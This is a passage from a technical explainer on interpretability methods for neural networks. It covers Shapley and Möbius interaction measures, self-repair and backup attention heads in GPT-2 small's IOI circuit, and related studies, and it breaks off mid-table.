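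Removing one expert in the second layer lowered average accuracy by 16%, while removing the other seven had little effect. Dixit and colleagues take this as a sign that some experts are redundant. They also accept that individual contributions cannot show whether two units have overlapping functions, so they propose analysing pairs.

### Three mechanisms with the same score

Two parts are enough to show the limitation. With only two orders in which to restore them, we can calculate their Shapley values for each gate by hand.

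| Gate | Gain from restoring the first part | Gain from restoring the second | Shapley value of each part | True loss from removing one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each part comes first in one order and second in the other, so its value is 0.5 for all three gates. The rules allow only this value, because the parts are interchangeable and their values must add up to 1. As a component model, the Shapley value correctly predicts that removing both parts lowers the output by 1. It also predicts that removing one part lowers the output by 0.5, which is right for the ADDER but wrong for the other two gates.

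COAR's scores differ between the gates when few parts are missing. With 10% missing, they are 0.9 for AND, 0.1 for OR and 0.5 for ADDER. But we can only interpret these numbers because we know how the gates work. In a real network, a score of 0.1 might belong to one of two perfect substitutes, or to a weak part that adds 0.1 whatever else is present. A single list of additive scores can't distinguish these cases, even if the scores are estimated accurately. Fitting the scores again with more parts missing would help, because the substitute's score should rise and the weak part's should stay the same.

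### Component models with interactions

A component model can include interactions between components as well as a score for each one, but the number of possible terms grows quickly. ResNet-50's 22,720 filters form about 258 million pairs, far more than anyone could estimate from 100,000 runs without knowing which pairs matter.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, used decision trees to find interactions between heads. They took the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B, set random subsets to zero and recorded the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history. They then fitted *gradient-boosted trees*, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A tree can branch on whether one head is present and then, within that branch, on whether another is, so it can represent an interaction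 between the two. They converted the trees into a sum of terms for single heads and groups of heads, and kept only the largest terms.

They used this model to choose which heads to remove. At every pruning level they tested, in early, middle and late layers, the pruned network answered new questions more accurately than one pruned with additive Lasso scores. Interactions also made up more of the fitted model in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer, so additive scores are probably less reliable for late heads than for early ones. In simulations, Butler and colleagues found that the trees work less well when a group of parts has a strong joint effect but its smaller subgroups have none.

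Interaction terms may not be worth including when the goal is to find a few important heads. Bair and colleagues' additive method used 300 measurements across all 1,024 heads and found five whose removal hurt GSM8K performance about as much as removing the five that ProxySPEX found with 500 measurements. But ProxySPEX used only a tenth of its original number of measurements and searched only three layers. The comparison also doesn't test which method better predicts the effect of removing many heads, where interactions should matter most.

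Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, include interactions among three parts. They studied transformers that classify *jets*, the sprays of particles that come out of collisions in an accelerator. For each jet, they added small random changes to the particles' measurements 50,000 times and trained a second network to predict how the classifier's logits would change. This second network, or *surrogate*, is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which is built from smooth learned curves and is therefore easy to differentiate. If $\hat g$ is the surrogate and $x_i$, $x_j$ and $x_k$ describe three particles, the interactions are

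$$I_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 \hat g}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}, \qquad I_{ijk} = \frac{\partial^3 \hat g}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j\, \partial x_k}$$

Both would be zero everywhere if the effects of the particles added up. Each jet has at most 32 particles, so there are at most 496 pairs and 4,960 triples.

The surrogate typically explained 99% of the variance on changes it had not been fitted to for the Particle Transformer, which receives information about pairs of particles. It explained 85–88% for an ordinary eight-layer transformer. In jets with two prongs, the pairs that interacted strongly in the Particle Transformer tended to contribute most to a standard measure of how a jet's energy is spread, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. The ordinary transformer showed almost no such relation, and the results for triples were weaker.

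These figures are not comparable with COAR's 42%, because predicting the response to small changes is much easier than predicting the effect of removing a thousand filters. Also, the parts in this study are particles in the input, so the study shows how to fit higher-order terms but doesn't measure how the effects of a network's own heads or neurons combine.

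## Finding parts that take over when others are removed

Removing an attention head that contributes strongly to an answer sometimes barely changes the answer, because other parts of the network make up for the loss. This is called *self-repair*. Some of these parts are *backups*, which matter little in the intact network but much more once another part is removed. The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, which completes the Mary sentence.

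### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards. They used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the choice between "Mary" and "John", then the heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. This gave 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy "John" into the position of the word after it |
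| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it was |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first, which supplies the same information by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final word, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
| Name movers | 3 | At the final word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
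| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to the same name and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly copy names to the output when the name movers are missing |

The name movers seem to copy names in general. Wang and colleagues calculated the output of each one if it attended only to a given name, and that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time. For an average head, the figure was below 20%.

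The S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals: which name is repeated, and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues copied these heads' outputs from altered sentences to change each signal separately. The resulting logit difference was close to

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is correct, unrelated or reversed. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. The two signals therefore combine almost additively, even though both act through the name movers' attention, and position counts for more than twice as much as the name.

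### How the backups came to light

Every group contains several heads that do similar work, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They replaced the outputs of the three known name movers with averages and expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching with those three removed, and selected the eight heads outside the other groups whose direct effect was now above 2%.

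Four of these eight closely resemble the name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two attend mainly to "John". Wang and colleagues call the choice of eight arbitrary and report that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

Gong and colleagues later measured how the two groups interact. They set heads to zero, using prompts on which the intact model's logit difference was 2.57:

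| Heads removed | Sum of the separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the effects of the heads are nearly additive. Removing each group separately reduces the lead by amounts that add up to only 0.58, but removing both together reduces it by 1.30, so the interaction between the groups is 0.72. For a random set of the same number of heads, the effects were approximately additive, although Gong and colleagues give no figures for this. With all eleven heads removed, 1.27 of the lead remains, so other parts of the model must also favour the right name.

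The direct contributions show where the repair comes from:

| Direct contribution to the logit difference | Intact | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers had supplied 2.52, but removing them caused a drop of only 0.28. The eight backups made up 1.11 of the loss, about half of the self-repair in this circuit. The other 133 heads made up slightly more, 1.17, as their combined contribution switched from against the right name to for it. Wang and colleagues had already seen part of this change. Without the name movers, both negative name movers pushed less strongly against the right name, and one began to push towards it.

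### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed *conditional co-ablation* to find backups without knowing in advance which heads they are. The analyst supplies a set of parts $S$, here the three name movers, and the method ranks the remaining heads:

1. Remove each head $u$ from the intact network and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove all of $S$ and record the new output.
3. With $S$ still missing, remove each head $u$ and measure how much further the output changes.
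4. Rank the heads by how much their effect grew between steps 1 and 3.

If $z_M$ is the list of logits after removing the set $M$, and $z_0$ the list for the intact model, a head's score is

$$\mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar v)^2$$

averaged over the prompts. Here $p_t$ is the intact model's probability for token $t$, and $\bar v$ is the average of the changes $v_t$, weighted by those probabilities. A change that raises every logit equally counts for nothing, and the analyst doesn't need to know the right answer. The change in a head's effect on the logits combines its interactions of every order with the removed set. Scoring all the heads took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B on one graphics processor.

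Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight known backups among the 141 heads left after excluding the name movers. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, and would be 0.5 for random guessing.

| Score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact network | 0.603 |
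| Best gradient estimate from the intact network | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head when the name movers are missing | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Comparing the two states matters more than how the analyst measures each effect. When Gong and colleagues calculated the same difference from a version of the AtP\* gradient estimates, the area was 0.938. Dividing the second effect by the first instead of subtracting gave 0.984, although the ratio becomes unstable when the first effect is close to zero.

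Although the area was 0.941, only four of the eight known backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads, and about six were among the top 20. Some of the other high-scoring heads may be real backups that Wang and colleagues didn't include. All the known backups are in the last three layers, which could have made the task too easy, but the area was still 0.909 when the ranking covered only those layers.

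A more serious objection is that Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers, so one might expect a method based on the same removal to find them. Gong and colleagues therefore chose a second set of five dormant heads using only the intact model. These heads attend to the right name and would copy it, but contribute little to the output. Conditional co-ablation found these heads as well, with an area of 0.983.

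### Is it specific to the name movers?

Gong and colleagues checked whether the ranking just reflects disturbance in general. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average area of about 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

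The method works better when the primary set is missing some heads than when it includes unrelated ones. Supplying only one of the three name movers still gave an area of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to all three reduced the area to 0.74. An analyst who isn't sure which heads belong to the primary set should therefore start with the few they are most sure of.

Gong and colleagues also checked whether the selected heads help repair the output. They removed the name movers and fixed the outputs of the eight top-scoring heads at their values in the intact model, so that these heads couldn't respond to the removal. Fixing them removed a further 0.90 of the logit difference, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and 0.27 for random heads.

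Finally, they tested whether adding the selected heads made an incomplete circuit behave more like the full model. They removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model and compared how far the logit difference fell in each. They call the gap between the two falls *incompleteness*, a special case of the general completeness test. It was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups, 0.30 with the eight known backups added, and 0.24 with the eight heads from conditional co-ablation added instead. Adding eight random heads gave no improvement (0.50).

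But a small gap doesn't prove that the analyst has found the right heads. Choosing heads by the size of their effect after the removal, without subtracting their earlier effect, narrowed the gap further, to 0.18, although only one of those eight heads was a known backup. Removing the heads found by conditional co-ablation along with the name movers also didn't closely reproduce the effect of removing the known backups, as the logit difference was off by an average of 0.99 per prompt, compared with 1.24 for random heads.

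### Why the intact network can hide a backup

A fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary part is present and 0 when it is missing, and let the output be

$$q + (1-q)\,b$$

The backup $b$ and an irrelevant part $n$ both have an activity of 1, and removing either sets its activity to 0. While the primary part is present, the output is 1 whatever the value of $b$, so removing $b$ changes nothing and the output's gradient with respect to $b$ is $1 - q = 0$. Removing $n$ also changes nothing, and its gradient is also 0, because $n$ doesn't appear in the formula. Any score based only on a part's own activity, gradient and single-removal effect must therefore rate the two equally. Once the primary part is gone, the output equals $b$, so removing the backup lowers it from 1 to 0.

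More precise measurements of the intact network wouldn't help, since the two parts' measurements are identical. The proof doesn't cover every kind of evidence, though. Someone who knew the whole formula would recognise the backup. There are also clues to real backups, because they resemble the parts they replace and are rarely fully dormant. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers gave an area of 0.93. Ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 0.96, but this requires knowing what a name mover does. These rankings can suggest candidates, but only removing the name movers can confirm that a candidate takes over.

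### Evidence from other behaviours and models

The evidence for conditional co-ablation is much weaker outside the IOI backups. Gong and colleagues removed four groups of heads from GPT-2 small, using three kinds of prompt for each, and measured how much of the repair came from each remaining head. The method's ranking agreed with this measure in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

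They also tested eight other models with up to 8 billion weights on repeated sequences of random tokens. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads and the ten heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest. In every model, this did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing ten random heads. However, removing heads chosen by their effect in the intact network did more damage still in three of the eight models, and the adapted AtP\* score did slightly better on average. Removing any important head does damage, whether or not it is a backup, so this test can't show that the method finds backups in these models.

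Self-repair is well established beyond GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named it after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They studied a language model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated whole layers one at a time, substituting values from other prompts, and compared every later layer's direct contribution to the model's top answer before and after.

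In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute much more, while most of the others hardly changed. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where later parts restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was also regular, with the ablated layer's original contribution explaining 92% of its variance at attention layer 23. Early layers behaved differently because they contribute almost nothing directly but have large effects through later parts.

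Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether the effect also occurs with single heads and ordinary text. For several models, they ablated heads one at a time using values from other passages. For models in the Pythia family they used a million tokens of training text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

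where $\Delta$ means the change after ablation and DE is the head's direct contribution to the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the original contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct contributions, the contribution had no clear relation to the effect of ablation. This variation makes it risky to correct ablation scores by a fixed percentage.

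### What causes self-repair

Some self-repair comes from the shared scale of the final normalisation, and doesn't require any later head or neuron to respond. Removing a head often lowers the scale, because the head's output tends to point in the same direction as the outputs of other parts, and this enlarges all the remaining contributions. If $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the scale before and after ablation, Rushing and Nanda show that for a head with nothing after it,

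$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and the scale falls by about 2%, so that $\sigma/\sigma' = 1.02$. The first term adds $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, so the small change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution.

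Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers. They warn against treating this figure as precise, partly because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. The effect also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation scale fell on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most when they replaced its output with values from other text, and on all of those tokens when they replaced it with zeros. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

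Normalisation doesn't explain the IOI backups. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scale at its value in the intact model, the known backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads became negative. The area under the curve rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

Another cause of the repair is that later MLP blocks erase less. When a head is removed, a block that had been cancelling part of its output has less to cancel, so the logit falls by less than the head's direct contribution. McGrath and colleagues found that this effect accounted for a larger share of the repair when the ablated layer was deeper, and for almost all of it at layer 23.

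A small number of neurons can do much of this erasing. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP block made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, and these changes largely cancelled out, so the few large changes are only part of the explanation.

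Later attention heads can also respond by contributing more to the output, as the IOI backups seem to do. This can't explain all eight backups, because two of them are in layer 9 and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, so removing the name movers can't change what these two write. Any growth in their direct contributions must come from the final normalisation.

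It's unclear why training would produce heads that respond to damage. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause is *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout and still repaired itself, so dropout can't be necessary, although it may have contributed in GPT-2. They speculate that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that still work when parts break.

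Rushing and Nanda propose instead that backups are ordinary heads. In their account, many heads can do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. If that head is missing, a later one usually does the job. As evidence, they report that the IOI backups also copy names in ordinary text, and that they begin to copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

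Some heads seem to have no substitute when they are removed. Rushing and Nanda saw no sign of self-repair for previous-token and induction heads, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal. Gong and colleagues' results for IOI also suggest a lack of substitutes. Removing the S-inhibition heads reduced the logit difference by 1.31 and removing the induction heads reduced it by 1.34, compared with 0.28 for the name movers.

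### Recovery from corrupted inputs

A model can also recover when the damage is in its input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers only on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then tested them on sequences with 10–90% of the numbers corrupted. The models often still gave the right next number. Garg and Beck found similar recovery in five language models with 1–32 billion weights after deleting, replacing or misspelling words in questions.

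Copying clean activity into the corrupted runs showed where it made a difference. In the first layer of the ten-layer transformer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer the pattern had reversed, and in late layers nearly all the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. The large models showed the same shift, at depths that varied with the task.

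Ablating all eight heads in a single layer of the ten-layer transformer left accuracy close to normal, averaged over which layer was ablated. Garg and Beck infer that recovery from bad inputs builds up across the residual stream and doesn't depend on a particular group of heads. The result doesn't show that each layer contributes little, because the average could hide one important layer and other layers may have compensated for the ablation. Garg and Beck treat this recovery as related to self-repair but distinct, and their experiments don't show that the two share a mechanism.

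### Which part deserves the credit

If either of two heads could produce "Mary" on its own, removing one at a time gives neither any credit, while the Shapley value gives each half. Neither method shows which head produced the word in a particular run. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility belongs to the layer that acts in the intact network or to the parts that would compensate for its loss. They suggest looking for an answer in the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality.

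Roughly, one version of that theory counts a part as a cause if changing it would change the outcome while certain other parts stay as they actually were. For IOI, this means removing the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. By Gong and colleagues' figures, the loss is then $0.28 + 0.57 = 0.85$, about three times the loss when the backups' outputs can change. This method therefore gives the name movers more credit for the intact model's answer than simple removal does, and it credits the backups only with what they contribute when the name movers are present.

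The same test doesn't separate two heads that are both fully active. When one is removed and the other is held in place, the remaining head is still enough to produce the answer, so it makes more sense to credit the pair.

A small removal effect can mean that a head has a substitute or that later parts were already cancelling most of its output. In the second case, called erasure, no other part takes over when the head is removed. The analyst can distinguish the two cases by checking how the later parts changed. A backup's contribution becomes more positive after the removal, while an eraser's becomes less negative.

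How credit should be assigned also depends on the purpose. The name movers better explain what produced "Mary" in a given run, but someone who wants to eliminate the behaviour has to deal with the backups as well. Otherwise, Gong and colleagues warn, an analyst may conclude that a behaviour has been removed when other parts of the network have taken it over.

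## Measuring how parts interact

Gong and colleagues could measure how the name movers interact with their backups because they already knew which heads to remove first. Finding unsuspected interactions requires a definition of interaction that covers groups of any size, and a way to search those groups.

Let $E(T)$ be the drop in the output after removing the set of parts $T$. The interaction between two parts is their joint effect minus their two single effects, which gives +1 for an OR gate, −1 for an AND gate and 0 for an ADDER. A positive value indicates *redundancy*, where either part can replace the other, so the output drops only when both are removed. A negative value indicates *synergy*, where the output depends on having both parts, so removing the second does little further harm once the first is gone.

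### Groups of three or more

For a larger group $S$, we take the joint effect and subtract everything that its smaller subgroups already explain. This works out as

$$I(S) = \sum_{R \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|R|}\,E(R)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of parts in $S$. Mathematicians call this the Möbius transform, and game theorists call the terms *Harsanyi dividends*, after the economist John Harsanyi. Adding up the terms for all the subsets of $T$ gives back $E(T)$ exactly. Sharing each term equally among its members gives the Shapley value, which is why OR and AND gates looked the same by that measure. In an OR gate, the two parts share a single term of 1. In an AND gate, each part has its own term of 1 and half of a shared −1. Either way, each part gets 0.5.

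Three parts already allow arrangements that pairs can't reveal:

| Output is 1 if | Loss from removing one part | Two parts | All three | Each pair's term | Triple's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one part is present (OR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| All three are present (AND) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| At least two are present (majority) | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | −2 |

In the three-way OR, removing any single part or any pair has no effect. The sign of the three-way interaction term doesn't distinguish redundancy from synergy, because the term is +1 for both OR and AND.

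Redundancy among many parts is common. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give the example of a classifier that decides whether a long sentence is in French. Replacing any one word with an English word hardly changes the answer, but replacing all of them changes it.

Computing the full expansion requires measuring the effect of removing every subset of parts. Ten parts have 1,024 subsets, but 100 parts have about $10^{30}$. Those 100 parts form only 4,950 pairs, so we can measure just the pairs if we assume that interactions among larger groups add nothing.

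### Every subset of ten heads

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested every subset of ten heads from GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. The ten were three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, and one head each from the induction, duplicate token and previous token groups. For each of the 1,024 subsets, they kept the subset's heads, replaced the others with their mean outputs, and measured the average logit difference on 30 prompts. Doing this for five samples of prompts took about 21 minutes in total on one ordinary processor.

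Let $V(C)$ be the logit difference when the heads in $C$ are kept. For heads $i$ and $j$, they calculated

$$\Delta_{ij}(C) = V(C \cup \{i,j\}) - V(C \cup \{i\}) - V(C \cup \{j\}) + V(C)$$

for each of the 256 sets $C$ that can be formed from the other eight heads. This measures what the two heads add together beyond what they add separately, so its sign is the opposite of the removal measure's: positive values indicate synergy and negative values redundancy. A pair's synergy score is the largest positive value over all 256 sets, and its redundancy score is the size of the most negative one. The table shows averages over the pairs of each kind.

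| Pair | Number of pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Name mover and S-inhibition | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

Much of this fits Wang and colleagues' earlier account of the circuit. S-inhibition heads read what induction heads write at the second "John", so each does little without the other. The duplicate token head can supply the same information as the induction head, and the two are purely redundant with each other.

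The name movers are harder to classify because the result depends on which other heads the analysis includes. Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs with the same role as mainly redundant, but their averages show more synergy than redundancy for both the name movers and the S-inhibition heads. When they extended the analysis to 26 heads, the name movers' redundancy (0.236) slightly exceeded their synergy (0.203).

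The exact sizes of the scores also call for caution. Taking the largest value over 256 sets favours extremes, and random error alone would make both scores positive. An appendix reports a difference of only 0.193 between synergy and redundancy for the most synergistic pair, an induction head and an S-inhibition head. That figure can't be right if the four pairs of that kind average 0.380.

Some heads show almost no effect when restored alone. With the other nine ablated, restoring one name mover changed the logit difference by −0.052, and restoring the previous token head changed it by −0.020. With the most favourable set of other heads active, restoring the same two heads raised it by 0.534 and 0.441. This makes sense for a previous token head, whose output helps only if an induction head is there to use it. Aghilar and colleagues also count a second name mover among the heads with almost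 no effect alone, but restoring it alone lowered the logit difference by 0.235, about as much as restoring one of the S-inhibition heads raised it (0.222).

Their single-head score comes from denoising, which is known to miss AND gates. Removing the same heads from the intact model might have revealed them, so the result doesn't show that every kind of single patching would miss them.

### Why one signed number is not enough

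Two parts can be redundant in one situation and synergistic in another. In the majority example, when the third part is present, either $a$ or $b$ is enough for a majority, so they are redundant and their removal interaction is +1. When the third part is absent, both are needed, so they are synergistic and the interaction is −1. The average of these two values is 0, the same as for two parts whose effects add up. Reporting only the intact network's value of +1 would hide the synergy.

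Separate scores for synergy and redundancy avoid this cancellation, but they don't show when each occurs. Finding that out requires the higher-order terms of the expansion. For example, the triple term of −2 in the majority function means that each pair's redundancy depends on the third part.

Aghilar and colleagues prove a related result for the exclusive-or (XOR) of three random binary inputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing two of the inputs reveals nothing about the output, because the third is as likely to flip it as not. Some standard measures of pair interaction therefore give every pair a score of zero, although the three inputs together determine the output. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as scores of +1/4 or −1/4, which wrongly suggest weak pair interactions. The researchers prove this only for XOR and say explicitly that it isn't a universal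 impossibility result. The majority example is more practical, because backups that matter only in damaged networks behave similarly.

### Assuming that few interactions matter

SPEX, a method from 2025, avoids testing every subset by assuming that only a few interactions are large and that each involves only a few parts. It uses a Fourier transform over subsets. If there are $n$ parts and $f(S)$ is the output with only the parts in $S$ intact, the coefficient for a group $T$ is

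$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S)$$

The Fourier coefficient for a pair is a quarter of the average of $\Delta_{ij}(C)$ over every possible state of the other parts. The Möbius terms instead use the intact network as their baseline. Fixed formulas can convert all the Fourier coefficients into Möbius terms or Shapley values.

A hundred parts form about 79 million groups of up to five. Butler and colleagues report that SPEX can learn interactions within groups of this size from about 20,000 runs. Their own method, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many because it also assumes that a large interaction among several parts comes with large terms for subgroups of those parts.

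They checked this assumption on examples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, where the parts were words and image patches. They ran SPEX until its coefficients explained over 90% of the variance in the output. They then took each group of parts with one of the largest coefficients and looked at the smaller groups formed by removing one part. On average, more than 80% of these smaller groups also had large coefficients.

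The hierarchy allows ProxySPEX to use decision trees, which branch on one part at a time. In the three-way XOR, no single part changes the average output, so there is no basis for choosing a tree's first branch. Redundant parts are easier to find. In the three-way OR, the coefficients for single parts, pairs and the triple all have a size of 1/8, because random removals sometimes take away both of a part's substitutes. But very large redundant groups are still hard to find. If any one of ten parts is enough, each coefficient has a size of only about 0.001.

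In Llama-3.1-8B, ProxySPEX found that interactions between attention heads in the same layer grew more important in later layers. Heads in the same layer can't receive each other's output, so these interactions must arise later, either in the rest of the network or in the measure itself. The measure was accuracy, which can create interactions even when the heads' effects on the logits add up. Suppose the right answer's logit leads by 1.5 and two heads each supply 1 of that lead. Removing either head leaves the answer right, but removing both makes it wrong, so the heads are redundant in accuracy even though their effects on the logit difference are additive. Little of the network remains after the last three layers that Butler and colleagues studied, so I expect the measure to be responsible for some of the interaction there.

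Bair and colleagues treat all interactions as noise. When $k$ of $N$ heads matter, the number of measurements they need is roughly proportional to $k \log(N/k)$. With five important heads, going from 1,024 to 2,048 heads raises this number by only 13%. They claim only that the few heads a task depends on combine approximately additively. As with Shah and colleagues' edits, success in finding damaging heads doesn't confirm even this limited claim.

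### Splitting a function by resampling

MacLeod and colleagues define interactions by replacing inputs, or parts, with values drawn from a chosen set of data. They split a function exactly into its average, a term for each input, a term for each pair, and so on. For $f(x,y) = xy$, with average inputs $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, the terms at a particular point $(x_0, y_0)$ are

$$x_0 y_0 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[xy]}_{\text{average}} + \underbrace{(x_0-\mu_x)\mu_y}_{x \text{ alone}} + \underbrace{(y_0-\mu_y)\mu_x}_{y \text{ alone}} + \underbrace{(x_0-\mu_x)(y_0-\mu_y) - \mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}_{\text{pair}}$$

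Suppose $x$ averages 2 and $y$ averages 3, the inputs are independent, and the point is (4, 5). The function's value of 20 splits into 6 for the average, 6 for $x$, 4 for $y$ and 4 for the pair. If the inputs tended to rise together, with a covariance of 1, the average would be 7 and the pair's term would be 3. Some of the joint effect would then be normal for those data and need no special explanation.

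This method doesn't assume that interactions are few or small, but its results depend on the data used for resampling, and terms for large groups take a lot of computation. MacLeod and colleagues point out that an analyst who leaves interactions unmeasured is assuming that they are zero. They suggest a quick check, which is ablating a set of heads together and comparing the result with the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone. A difference proves that some of the heads interact, but agreement could mean either that none do or that several interactions cancel out.

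The three name mover heads may be an example of cancellation. Gong and colleagues found that the effects of removing them were nearly additive, but Aghilar and colleagues found both synergy and redundancy among the same heads, depending on which other heads were present. The two experiments used different ablations, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

### Gradients and whole paths

Gradients can replace removals if a model is smooth enough. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) measured interactions between pairs of inputs by applying integrated gradients twice. The first application scores each input, and the second measures how much every other input contributed to that score. They compared two models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a transformer, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad".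 A simpler network rated it negative with 97.6% confidence and had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". Single-word scores would not have shown that the transformer had learned how negation works.

*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) extends the idea to triples and larger groups by applying the operation repeatedly. At every order, the terms add up to the change in the output from a baseline, but they differ from Möbius terms. For the function $xy$ with a baseline of zero, applying the operation twice assigns half of the output to the pair and a quarter to each input alone, although neither input has any effect while the other is zero. Both studies deal with input features, not a network's internal parts.

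*Path contributions* follow the signal through the network instead. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* defines a path as a chain of units, one per layer, from the input to the output. If $A^l$ is the activity of the path's unit in layer $l$, and $\alpha$ moves the input $x$ gradually from a baseline to its actual value, the path contributes

$$C = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A^2}{\partial A^1}\,\frac{\partial A^1}{\partial x}\,\frac{dx}{d\alpha}\; d\alpha$$

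to the output $y$. The paths through a neuron add up to the neuron's contribution, and all the paths together add up to the total change in the output. Even a small network has far too many paths to list, so the method searches for the strongest ones. It calculates an upper limit for all the paths that share the same beginning, and explores the most promising beginnings first. This search was fast enough to run on a laptop for a 12-layer network with about $10^{28}$ paths.

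In a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the method showed that one neuron was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3 because strong positive and negative paths leading from it nearly cancelled out. In a model of the mouse retina, three of the 256 paths between cell types were enough to reproduce the pattern of light that one output cell responded to at a given moment, with a correlation of 0.95. These are selected examples, and the experiments cover image classifiers and the retina but no language model.

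A path contribution measures how much passes along one route, not how parts interact. In a toy network that computes $a + b - ab$, either input alone can bring the output to 1, so the inputs are redundant. When both equal 1, each receives a contribution of 0.5, which is also its Shapley value. The redundancy affects both contributions but cannot be identified from either.

These methods rest on quite different assumptions:

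| Method | Number of important interactions | Size of the groups involved |
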